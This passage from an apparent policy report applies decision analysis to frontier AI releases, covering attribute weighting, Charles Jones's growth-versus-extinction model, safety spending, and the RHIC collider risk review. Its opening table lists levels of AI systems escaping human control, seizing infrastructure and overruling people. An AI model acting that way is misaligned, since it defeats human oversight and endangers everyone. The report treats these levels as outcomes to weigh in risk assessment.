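| 1 | Some copies escape control, and people stop them within a month | One company dominates an industry, but courts and regulators can restrain it |
| 2 | Some copies stay out of control for over a year, and people can only contain them | One group can ignore the courts of its own country |
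| 3 | AI systems hold infrastructure that no government can take back | One group rules a major country, and nobody can remove it peacefully |
| 4 | People can no longer overrule AI systems on important public matters | One group rules most of the world, and nobody can remove it |

The levels are in order of severity, but the steps between them aren't equal, so the decision-maker has to score how bad each one is. The five levels of lost control, numbered 0 to 4, might score 0, 2, 10, 50 and 100. Then a guaranteed level 2 outcome has a badness of 10, while a coin toss between level 0 and level 4 has an expected badness of 50. Averaging the raw levels would give 2 in both cases and hide the difference.

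### Testing the list

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard tests for a list of attributes in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The list should be complete, covering every kind of outcome that could change the choice. Each attribute should be measurable, so that the analyst can rate each option on it and the decision-maker can understand the rating. No outcome should count twice. The list should also be as short as the other tests allow, and the analyst should be able to deal with the attributes a few at a time.

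California's threshold is measurable but leaves out many outcomes. The longer list counts some outcomes twice because it includes defensive gains. Patching a flaw is good because it prevents deaths, economic losses and blackouts, which already have their own rows. The number of patched flaws can help estimate those rows, but it should have no weight of its own. Similarly, the output that factories lose in a blackout belongs under economic loss or disruption, but not both.

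A decision-maker can combine deaths and lives saved into a single row, net deaths, if they think causing a death is exactly as bad as failing to prevent one. If they think causing a death is worse, they need a separate row for each. The hurricane analysts faced a similar question when they added a cost for the government's responsibility.

### Swing weights and a worked example

The usual way to combine attributes is the additive utility formula:

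U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Each u is an option's score on one attribute, from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. Each w is that attribute's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Swing weighting is one way to set the weights. The decision-maker imagines an outcome with every attribute at its worst level and chooses the one attribute she would most like to move to its best level. That change, or swing, gets 100 points. She scores the other swings in proportion, so one that is half as valuable gets 50. The analyst then divides each swing's points by the total to get its weight.

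Suppose a developer can either release a model to everyone now, with filters, or give it to defenders for nine weeks first. To keep the example small, assume the options differ on only three attributes. All the figures are invented, and those for the two options are expected values.

| Attribute | Best to worst level | Release now | Defenders first | Swing points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
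| Net deaths | 0 to 400 | 120 | 60 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Person-days without a critical service | 0 to 40 million | 16 million | 8 million | 50 | 0.2 |
| Income forgone through delay | $0 to $4 billion | $0 | $2 billion | 100 | 0.4 |

If each score falls in a straight line from best to worst, releasing now scores 0.7, 0.6 and 1 on the three attributes, and defenders first scores 0.85, 0.8 and 0.5. The totals are:

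- Release now: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80
- Defenders first: 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.70

With these weights, releasing now is better. But many people would object that income can't matter as much as deaths. If asked how important each attribute is in general, they might choose weights of 0.6 for deaths, 0.3 for disruption and 0.1 for income. The totals then become 0.70 and 0.80, and the defenders-first option is better.

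The second set of weights is flawed because nobody looked at the ranges when choosing it. Swing weights compare the full ranges, here 400 deaths and a $4 billion loss, rather than life and money in general. One death is as bad as losing $10 million under the original weights, the same figure as in the earlier break-even example, and as bad as losing $60 million under the second set. A decision-maker may sincerely hold the higher value, but she should know that she has chosen it. If the analyst extended the range to 4,000 deaths without raising the weight on deaths, each death would count for a tenth as much as before.

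Adding the scores also requires additive independence, which means that the decision-maker's preferences depend only on the chances of each level of each attribute, not on which levels occur together. The analyst can test this for deaths and disruption by asking her to compare two coin tosses. The first gives the fewest deaths and the least disruption on heads, and the most deaths and the most disruption on tails. The second gives the fewest deaths and the most disruption on heads, and the most deaths and the least disruption on tails. Each attribute has the same chances in both tosses, so the condition holds only if she is indifferent between them. She might well prefer the second, because a power cut is worse when hospitals are full of casualties. The analyst would then need a formula with extra terms for combinations of levels.

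The condition is even less plausible for the worst outcomes. At level 4 on the control scale, an extra $4 billion of income may be worth very little to anyone, because people no longer decide how it is used.

### Why expected deaths can be too narrow

Comparing options by expected deaths alone, without the weights, ignores how fairly each option shares out the risk, as Keeney (1980) points out in *Equity and Public Risk*. He also proves that a preference for sharing risk equally conflicts with a preference for avoiding large accidents.

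For example, suppose one plan gives Ann a 20% risk of death and Bob none, while a fairer plan gives each of them an independent 10% risk. Expected deaths are 0.2 under both plans.

| Plan | Nobody dies | One person dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 20%, Bob 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Ann 10%, Bob 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

The fairer plan makes both extremes more likely. A decision-maker whose utility depends only on the number of deaths can prefer it only if she would rather toss a coin between no deaths and two deaths than accept one death for certain. Someone averse to large accidents would rather accept the one certain death.

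*Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) tested which preference people have. It compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of N with an independent 1-in-N risk of death for each member. In a large group, the independent risks would kill nobody 37% of the time and two or more people 26% of the time. Most respondents were averse to catastrophe, at least in this kind of choice.

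Keeney's proof assumes that the risks are independent, and in an AI-enabled epidemic they would not be. If Ann and Bob instead drew lots for who faces the 20% risk, each would have a 10% chance of dying, but they could not both die. So for a frontier model, the analyst should check whether fairness and avoiding catastrophe conflict before trading them off.

*Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) treats the number of deaths, the fairness of who ends up dying and the fairness of the process as separate concerns. *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) notes that the people put at risk by projects such as power plants may not be the people who benefit. One possible attribute for a model release is the added risk to the worst-placed group divided by the average added risk.

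It seems better to count each death equally and to list the other effects of a large disaster, such as the collapse of governments and food supplies, as separate attributes. Those effects are the main reason a disaster that kills a billion people is worse than a billion accidents that kill one person each. An analyst could instead express aversion to large accidents by giving each further death more weight than the one before, but it is hard to justify treating the thousandth victim's death as worse than the first's. An analyst who used the extra weight and also listed the other effects would probably count the same aversion twice.

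Such aversion can justify only a limited sacrifice. *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion* (Ayres and Sandilya, 1986) shows that someone who maximises expected utility can give up only a limited share of utility to prevent a catastrophe, and that this limit is proportional to the catastrophe's probability. If utility is 0 with the catastrophe and 1 without it, removing a 0.1% chance of it is worth at most 0.001, however much the decision-maker dreads it.

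### The case for a short list

Critics of long lists have a good argument that every extra attribute adds another chance to count something twice and another weight that somebody has to make up. In the worked example, an analyst might add defensive gains as a fourth attribute, with a weight of 0.2, and shrink the other weights to make room. If releasing now scores 0.3 on this attribute and defenders first scores 0.9, the totals become 0.70 for releasing now and 0.74 for defenders first, which reverses the ranking. But the figures for deaths and disruption already included the benefits of defenders' repairs, so the analyst has counted them twice.

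A short list of attributes still involves arbitrary weights. Comparing options by expected deaths alone gives disruption, income and loss of control a weight of zero, which few people would defend if they saw it written down. It is better to remove overlapping attributes and then find out how far the remaining weights can move before the ranking changes. In the three-attribute example, if disruption keeps half the weight of deaths, releasing now is better as long as the weight on income is above 0.25, which corresponds to valuing a death at less than $20 million. A decision-maker who values a death at $5 million would therefore choose the same option as one who values it at $15 million.

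## Valuing growth against extinction in Charles Jones's model

A decision-maker weighing the income a frontier model could create against a small risk that it helps cause human extinction has to know how much risk that income is worth. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, examined this trade-off for AI as a whole in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He asks how long a society should keep using an AI that speeds up growth but might cause human extinction. The figures below come from the working paper, which Jones says isn't meant to give an exact answer because nobody can measure some of the inputs precisely.

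### When to stop using the AI

In the simplest version, society chooses T, the number of years it will use the AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics short, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount forever. Expected utility is

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT)

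The first term is the probability of survival, N is the number of people, ρ is the discount rate, and u(c) is the utility one person gets from a year of consumption c. Consumption starts at c₀ today, and being dead has a utility of zero. N and ρ scale the whole expression, so they don't affect the best T.

One more year of AI raises each person's consumption by gc, which is worth gc × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra dollar. It also brings a probability δ of losing u(c). Society should therefore continue as long as

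v(c) < g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. US policymakers value the life of a typical 40-year-old at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. The average American consumes $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today. It rises as people get richer if the utility function has the curvature most economists assume.

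Jones's main example has growth of 10% a year, five times the US average over the past 150 years, and an extinction risk of 1% a year. The ratio g/δ is 10, so society should start using the AI and stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, the ratio is 5. A year of life is already worth six years of consumption, so society should never start. The cutoff is a risk of about 1.7% a year. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", and a reader who doubts that experts can tell 1% from 2% should doubt any recommendation that depends on the difference.

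### Why curvature matters so much

How long society should continue depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

The parameter γ is the curvature of utility. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar loses half its value to her if γ is 1 (log utility) and three-quarters if γ is 2. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead, and Jones sets it so that v is 6 today whatever the curvature. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the best plans are:

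| Curvature γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Accumulated extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. In Jones's model, forty years of AI raise utility from 6 to 10, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for that gain.

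If γ is 2 and today's consumption is 1, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and approaches but never reaches 7 as consumption grows. The first doubling of consumption adds a half, the second adds a quarter, and all later doublings together add no more than another quarter. Extinction reduces utility to 0. Even if AI made consumption infinite and the alternative was to stay at today's level forever, the planner should accept at most a 1/7 chance of extinction, because a 6/7 chance of 7 is worth the same as a certain 6.

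Assuming that income stops growing once the AI is switched off overstates the value of using the AI. If consumption instead grows at 2% a year after that, with a discount rate of 2%, the best period of use under log utility falls from 40 years to 30, and the accumulated risk of extinction falls to 26%. With the same growth and a γ of 2, the planner shouldn't use the AI at all. A year of use adds 2.5 units of utility through higher consumption, but the expected loss from a 1% chance of extinction rises to 3.25 units because people would lose a richer future.

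### The largest gamble worth taking

In the paper's other model, society takes a single gamble. With probability δ everyone dies at once, and otherwise people have the AI forever. The gamble is worth taking if δ is below

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

This cutoff is the break-even probability, calculated in utility instead of dollars. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, which is an extreme form of what economists call a singularity. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate.

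| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or 3, infinite consumption raises the cutoff only slightly above its level with 10% growth, because 10% growth soon brings people close to maximum utility anyway. If γ is 1 or less, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 100%, so any chance of survival would justify the gamble. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics prefers values above 1. Rejecting a utility function because of what it recommends is reasonable, but the low cutoffs then partly reflect the judgment that people shouldn't gamble with extinction, so they aren't independent evidence for that judgment.

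Lower mortality raises the cutoffs because AI then saves lives as well as putting them at risk. The ceiling on utility limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years of life. Without AI, the planner discounts later utility at 2% a year, which is 1% for deaths and 1% for time preference, net of births. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5% and makes a steady stream of utility worth a third more. That gain would justify a 25% risk of losing everything, which is why the cutoffs for γ of 2 or 3 all lie a little above 25%.

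The mortality result depends on the AI doubling life expectancy to 200 years. If medical research would achieve part of that increase without the AI, only the rest counts as a benefit of the AI. The result also depends on how the planner counts people. Births continue at the same rate, so fewer deaths mean a larger population, and the planner counts the additional people's utility in full.

Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the cutoff. When Jones lowers time preference, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same. If the AI halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too. Concern for the distant future is therefore not enough by itself to show that society should refuse the gamble.

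### Pricing everyone's death from small private risks

The value of a statistical life is the only measured fact about preferences in these calculations. Economists estimate it from how much people pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 workers each give up $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

That figure describes small risks. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk doesn't have $5 million to pay to avoid a 50% risk. The figure also reflects how people trade money against risk at their present income, whereas the AI gamble could make them many times richer. Utility functions with γ of 1.01 and 3 both match the value of 6 today, but their extinction-risk cutoffs for 10% growth are 35% and 1.9%, respectively.

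The evidence economists have on curvature doesn't support Jones's preferred range. *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a set of slides by Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, starts from studies finding that a 1% rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by 0.5 to 1%. In Jones's framework, that implies a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, a planner with any γ in that range would never switch the AI off, although extinction would eventually be certain. Few people would accept this, so either the estimates don't extend to incomes 50 times higher or the formula is wrong for gambles of this kind. harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts measured curvature at around 1.5, which would give a cutoff of about 10% for an AI that raises growth but not life expectancy.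 An analyst should show the result for several values of γ.

Private risks also differ from extinction in what survives. A worker who takes a dangerous job expects her children to inherit her savings and her country to carry on without her, so her wage doesn't measure what she would pay to prevent the loss of all that. Jones acknowledges that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people's instincts differ, which could justify lower cutoffs. A commenter in the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* goes further, objecting that the paper leaves out the real arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues risky options. This is partly unfair, because the single-gamble model does count people not yet born. But it has no term for the loss of languages, institutions and unfinished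 work, and one can't be derived from the value of a statistical life.

Finally, $10 million is an American average. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption. She would want to start using the AI at any yearly risk below 4%, compared with 1.7% for the average American. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* reports Jones's view that poorer countries may be more willing to take the risk. He also warns that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

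### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will develop AI anyway and asks what it should pay to reduce the danger. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many AI experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. At $10 million per life, and counting only people already alive, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000.

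How much to spend then depends on how much spending lowers the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, half of which no amount of spending can remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

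To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0 and 2% and a value of life between $5 million and $15 million.

| Simulated case | Average best spending, share of GDP | Runs where the best spending is zero | Runs where it is at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | 8.1% | 33% | 65% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 18.4% | 15% | 84% |
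| Only people now alive count, risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 13% | 87% |

The baseline seems inconsistent with Jones's own value of life. At $10 million per life, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000 to each person, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, even if GDP doesn't grow. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The formula measures the value of remaining life in years of consumption but counts only one of the ten years of spending. With all ten years counted, the best baseline spending on behalf of people now alive is zero, because even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety.

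The simulations use the same formula, so their averages are probably much too high. Even with the formula corrected, the share of runs that favour spending would depend on the ranges Jones chose, so it would not be the probability that spending is worthwhile. For example, the extinction risk is as low as one in 10,000 in only one draw in 200, so almost no runs reflect the view of someone who believes the risk is that low.

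A break-even test supports more modest spending without the formula. Jones argues in his August 2025 slides that $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. That is about $280 per American, which is worth paying once if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least one in 35,000. It is unclear whether any programme can do that, but the requirement is much weaker than the baseline's. If a developer can lower the risk cheaply by testing its model for longer, the case for doing so doesn't depend on whether society should spend 8% of GDP.

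### Pauses, population and repeated gambles

Jones notes that it may be best to delay the AI until safety research has lowered the risk. His single-gamble model can be used to calculate how much lower the risk would have to be. Suppose that γ is 2, the risk is 3% today, and consumption grows at 2% a year during a pause and 10% afterwards. Launching now is better than never launching, because 3% is below the 4.9% cutoff. A one-year pause is better still if it lowers the risk to below about 2.87%. If the AI would also halve the death rate, people would lose more by waiting, so the pause would have to lower the risk to about 2.4%.

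The best length for a pause can be easy to overlook. Suppose safety researchers need four years to halve the risk, and a shorter pause would not reduce it at all.

| Plan | Expected utility (a year at today's consumption = 6) |
|---|---|
| Never use the AI | 325.0 |
| Use it now | 331.4 |
| Use it after one year, risk still 3% | 331.0 |
| Use it after four years, risk 1.5% | 334.5 |

A four-year pause is the best plan, but a program that starts at zero and lengthens the pause only while each small step improves the result will stop at zero. Analysts need to search the whole range of delays, because a long pause can help even when a short one does harm.

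Assumptions about population can also change the answer on their own. harsimony, a pseudonymous blogger, assumes that a successful AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The accepted risk then rises from 30% in Jones's version to 52%, because a planner who adds up utilities counts twice as many people as twice as good. Still faster growth makes near-certain extinction acceptable under the formula. If each further increase in population counts for less, the accepted risk falls to 36% under a logarithmic rule and 8% under a more strongly curved one. None of these figures is valid under ethical theories that give no weight to creating additional people. Since measurements of AI can't settle how to value additional people, an analyst should report results with and without the population gain.

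harsimony also points out that a rule which looks acceptable for a single gamble can ensure ruin if society applies it repeatedly. A society that accepted a 4.9% risk ten times would have a 39% chance of extinction. But Jones's model doesn't recommend this if the planner recalculates the cutoff each time. With γ at 2, once people have 10% growth, the largest further risk worth taking for infinite consumption is 2.4%. The two risks together come to 7.1%, exactly the cutoff for making the whole jump at once. Recalculating keeps the total bounded because the remaining gains shrink. A developer that treats 4.9% as an allowance for every new model is counting the same benefit many times over.

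### From AI as a whole to one release

Other developers are building similar models, so no single release determines whether the world gets 10% growth, and the analysis should count only the benefit the release adds. If γ is 2 and releasing one model only brings the 10%-growth future forward by a month, the cutoff falls from 4.9% to about 0.016%, or one in 6,000. If the AI would also halve the death rate, the cutoff is about one in 1,800. These cutoffs apply only to the risk the release adds, as in the earlier break-even example.

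The analysis also needs outcomes between prosperity and extinction. Lashkari asks about existential catastrophes that don't end in death, such as a lasting concentration of economic and political power. The constructed scales for loss of control and concentration of power could provide these outcomes, but the decision-maker would have to judge for herself how much worse extinction is than a level 4 outcome, because wage studies can't measure that difference.

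Jones's planner chooses how long to use AI, whether to use it at all, or how much to spend on safety. A developer also has other options, such as staged access. Lashkari questions whether analysts can separate AI development from safety spending, because most proposals for reducing the risk also affect development. He also notes that people learn about the danger while they adopt the technology, so a developer may be able to stop after a warning sign. Jones's model excludes this possibility because it treats the risk as a single gamble that resolves at once.

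An analyst assessing a single AI model should also keep growth and extinction risk linked. Jones thinks AI is most likely to be dangerous in the same worlds where it transforms living standards. A new model that is too weak to speed up research is probably also too weak to cause extinction. Multiplying the average benefit by the average chance of survival would miss this link. The analyst should estimate benefit and risk together for each level of capability the model might have, then average over the levels.

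## Tiny probabilities of disaster and the RHIC particle collider

Jones made up the extinction risks in his model, but in 1999 physicists had to assess one for an actual machine. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light to study what comes out. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek set off the public concern almost by accident. In a published comment he dismissed the idea that RHIC might create a black hole, then added that it might produce strangelets, small lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the question, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

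### Strangelets and the survival of the Moon

Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would also contain a heavier kind, the strange quark. If it had a negative charge, it would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb it. It would then capture electrons until its charge was negative again, absorb another nucleus, and perhaps continue until it had converted the whole Earth. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000), the published version of the review, list four conditions for such a disaster:

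- Strange matter is stable in large amounts.
- Lumps small enough to come out of a collision last long enough to reach other matter.
- Collisions like RHIC's can produce such lumps.
- The most stable lumps have a negative charge.

The reviewers thought each condition unlikely and knew of no plausible way for a collision to make a dangerous strangelet. Collisions are hot and strangelets would be cold, so producing one this way would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Even a calculation that deliberately favored strangelet production gave a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ that RHIC would ever produce a typical dangerous strangelet.

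They also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years without turning it into strange matter. If nature has run n comparable collisions without a disaster, the probability of disaster per collision is unlikely to be much above 1/n. Experimenters expected about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions at RHIC over ten years, so the bound for the machine's lifetime is

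p < 2 × 10¹¹ / n

The hard part is deciding which collisions are comparable to RHIC's. Its two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and most strangelets would break up against other nuclei before they stopped. The reviewers allowed for this by dividing the number of lunar collisions by a million.

| Lunar collisions counted | n after the allowance | Bound on disaster over ten years |
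|---|---|---|
| Iron hitting iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator | 10²² | 1 in 50 billion |
| Iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nuclei about as heavy as gold hitting iron, at the older energy | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 500,000 |
| Nuclei about as heavy as gold hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | No limit |

Jaffe and colleagues trusted the first row, because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies and that iron is nearly as good as gold for making them. Someone who insists on matching RHIC's conditions as closely as possible would use the last row. Every row uses the same evidence, the Moon's survival, with different theoretical assumptions.

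Dar, De Rujula and Heinz made a more pessimistic assumption about the speed of strangelets, under which none would survive on the Moon, so they used evidence from stars instead. Cosmic rays also hit each other in space, and a forming star would sweep up any strangelets this produced, which would later destroy the star in something like a supernova. From the observed rate of supernovae, they derived a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for RHIC's lifetime. But Jaffe and colleagues report that this bound fails if strangelets last longer than a ten-millionth of a second and still decay before a star can form. They thought these assumptions contrived, but conceded that pessimistic enough assumptions could get around any purely empirical limit, so they relied on theory.

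### Whether a bound is small enough

The first version of the review, from 1999, gave two lunar bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 and described them as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought this description was plainly wrong. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he multiplied bounds on the risk by the world's population of six billion, which gave up to 120 expected deaths for the supernova bound and up to 60,000 for the reviewers' later lunar bound of 1 in 100,000.

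A bound is the largest risk that the evidence fails to rule out. The true risk could be zero, so Kent was not predicting 120 deaths. But anyone who says a bound is reassuring enough should be willing to go ahead even if the true risk is that high, and Kent thought the government would never have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people.

Kent also looked at British rules for nuclear waste, which limit the yearly risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people to one in a million. Scaled up to the world's population, that limit becomes about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 10⁻²² if future generations count. This comparison is less convincing, because the waste limit presumably reflects the costs and benefits of storing waste, which tell us little about colliders. Kent partly accepts that his limits leave out benefits. He replies that the comparison with 120 certain deaths already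 includes them, since people would reject those deaths while knowing what RHIC is for.

The reviewers revised their text, dropping the reassuring phrase and making no attempt to decide what risk would be acceptable. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, remarked that they had changed their position considerably. He later called the revision scientifically adequate, but as he understood it the US government had approved RHIC partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to get a new approval. De Rujula was less accommodating. *New Scientist* quoted him as calling it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But that is how anyone calculates expected deaths, so his objection would rule out the method as well as Kent's conclusion.

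In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed that the reviewers had taken too much reassurance from the Moon's survival. The Moon would have had practically no chance of surviving this long if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, but its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 100,000. At that level of risk, under the assumptions in the second row of the table, cosmic rays would by now have made one dangerous strangelet on the Moon on average, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. To rule out a risk with 95% confidence, the expected number of strangelets has to be about three, which raises the bound to 3 in 100,000.

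### Posner's cost-benefit calculation

Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge, did include the benefits when he analyzed the collider in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review of the book, gives his figures. Posner valued RHIC's research at $250 million a year for ten years and put its cost at $1.7 billion, which leaves a net benefit of $400 million. He valued extinction at minus $600 trillion by counting six billion deaths, doubling that to allow for people who would never be born, and multiplying by $50,000. With an extinction probability of 1 in 10 million a year and a discount rate of 3%, the expected loss over ten years is about $500 million, so the collider's net value is minus $100 million.

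The break-even probability on these figures is about 1 in 13 million a year, which is very close to the probability Posner chose. Posner also used an unusually low value of a life, reducing it about a hundredfold for risks below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such small risks. Parson found none of his reasons persuasive, and Posner himself used $2 million per life for a more likely disaster, the impact of an asteroid two kilometres wide. The table shows the expected loss over ten years for both values of a life and several probabilities, which can be compared with the $400 million net benefit.

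| Yearly probability of disaster | Loss at $50,000 per life | Loss at $2 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million (lunar bound, iron at RHIC's energy) | $5 billion | $205 billion |
| 1 in 10 million (Posner) | $0.5 billion | $20 billion |
| 1 in 500 million (supernova bound) | $10 million | $410 million |
| 1 in 500 billion (strongest lunar bound) | $10,000 | $410,000 |

The result depends far more on the probability than on the value of a life. Changing the value of a life multiplies the loss by 40, while moving from the bottom row to the top multiplies it by 500,000. Posner got his probability by picking a number between the two groups' bounds, one of which he took from an early draft. But a number between two upper limits isn't an estimate of the risk. The Harvard physicists whom The Harvard Crimson asked about his calculation all rejected it. If the theory is right, the probability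 is practically zero and the collider is worth the full $400 million.

Even at Posner's own probability, the collider becomes worth building if the yearly benefit is about 5% higher, or if about $100 million of the cost is treated as already spent. The second change seems fair for the decision to switch RHIC on, because the laboratory had built it by 1999. Parson doubted that numbers so easy to adjust would make the decision more rational, especially as the only evident way to limit the risk was to close or restrict the research. Kent suggested instead doing more theoretical work, and perhaps some cautious small experiments, before the full run.

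### When the safety argument may be wrong

A physicist who calculates a risk of one in a billion has shown only that the risk is one in a billion if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the total risk as

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the safety argument is sound, and P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose the stated risk is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 100 if it is. Then

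P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The total is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The total would be about the same if the stated risk were 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, spoke of even lower probabilities. Ord and colleagues use a milder example, setting both assumed values to 1 in 1,000, for a total of about one in a million.

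Their evidence on how often arguments fail comes mostly from other fields. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time. Leading physicists checking a doomsday argument may do better. But the supernova argument has about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake overall.

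In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in treating the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Observers would find their planet intact even if such disasters were common, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected bound was still below 10⁻¹² a year, so correcting the flaw did not reveal any great danger.

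That makes P(X|not A) the hardest term to estimate, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. An analyst can instead work backwards from the break-even probability, which is about 1 in 1.3 million over ten years on Posner's figures. If the safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the collider's benefits outweigh its expected costs only if the probability of disaster given a flaw is below about 1 in 1,300.

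One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without any plausible mechanism, holding the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. The correction also makes little difference to moderate risks, such as 10%.

A second argument helps if it can still hold when the first is flawed. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk in the worked example falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 90 million. But if they share an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the total risk is still about 1 in a million. Kent noted that the theoretical and empirical arguments for RHIC's safety overlap in this way.

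### From a collider to an AI model

The correction also applies to a developer's claim that its AI model is safe. Suppose a company concludes that a release would add a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe, but there is a 5% chance that its tests missed a dangerous capability, in which case the release would add a 1 in 100 chance. The total added risk is about 1 in 2,000, which is above the break-even probability of 1 in 5,000 in this report's first example. Reducing the company's estimate to 1 in a billion would barely change the total, but the release would become acceptable if the chance of a missed capability fell to just under 2%.

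Kent's advice on procedure also applies to frontier AI models. He wanted people to agree on acceptable risks before an experiment and to involve experts with no stake in it.

Cosmic rays had produced an enormous number of collisions before anyone built RHIC, but a new AI model has no such natural record, because nobody has used it before its developer trains it. If the developer runs a million tests without a disaster, it can be 95% confident only that the probability per use is below about three in a million. Even if the tests perfectly resembled real use, a billion uses could still produce about 3,000 disasters.

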